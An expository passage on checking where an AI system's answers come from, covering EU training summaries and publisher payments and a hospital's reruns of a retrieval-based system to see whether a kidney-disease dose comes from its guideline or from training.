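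The EU summaries can't replace these tests. A publisher may learn from a summary that its website was a major source, but not how much its text improved the model. SILO's store would make payments easier to calculate because the operator could measure how much each collection contributed to the answers, but this would work only for text in the store.

The hospital needs the saved prompt, the retrieved pages and the version of the model, but not any publisher's share. A pharmacist first checks whether the guideline states that dose for patients with kidney disease, and whether any other retrieved page disagrees. The hospital then reruns the system under three conditions: without the guideline, without any pages, and with a copy of the guideline that gives a slightly different dose. Answers can vary between runs, so it should repeat each test several times, which might take a few dozen runs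 in total.

Testing the system with an altered copy of the guideline matters most if the guideline may change. A system that recalls the dose from training can give the right answer and cite the right page today, then repeat the old dose after the guideline lowers it. If the system still gives the original dose when the copy lists a different one, the hospital knows that updating its documents won't reliably update the answers. It can find this out without knowing which training document the model learned the dose from.
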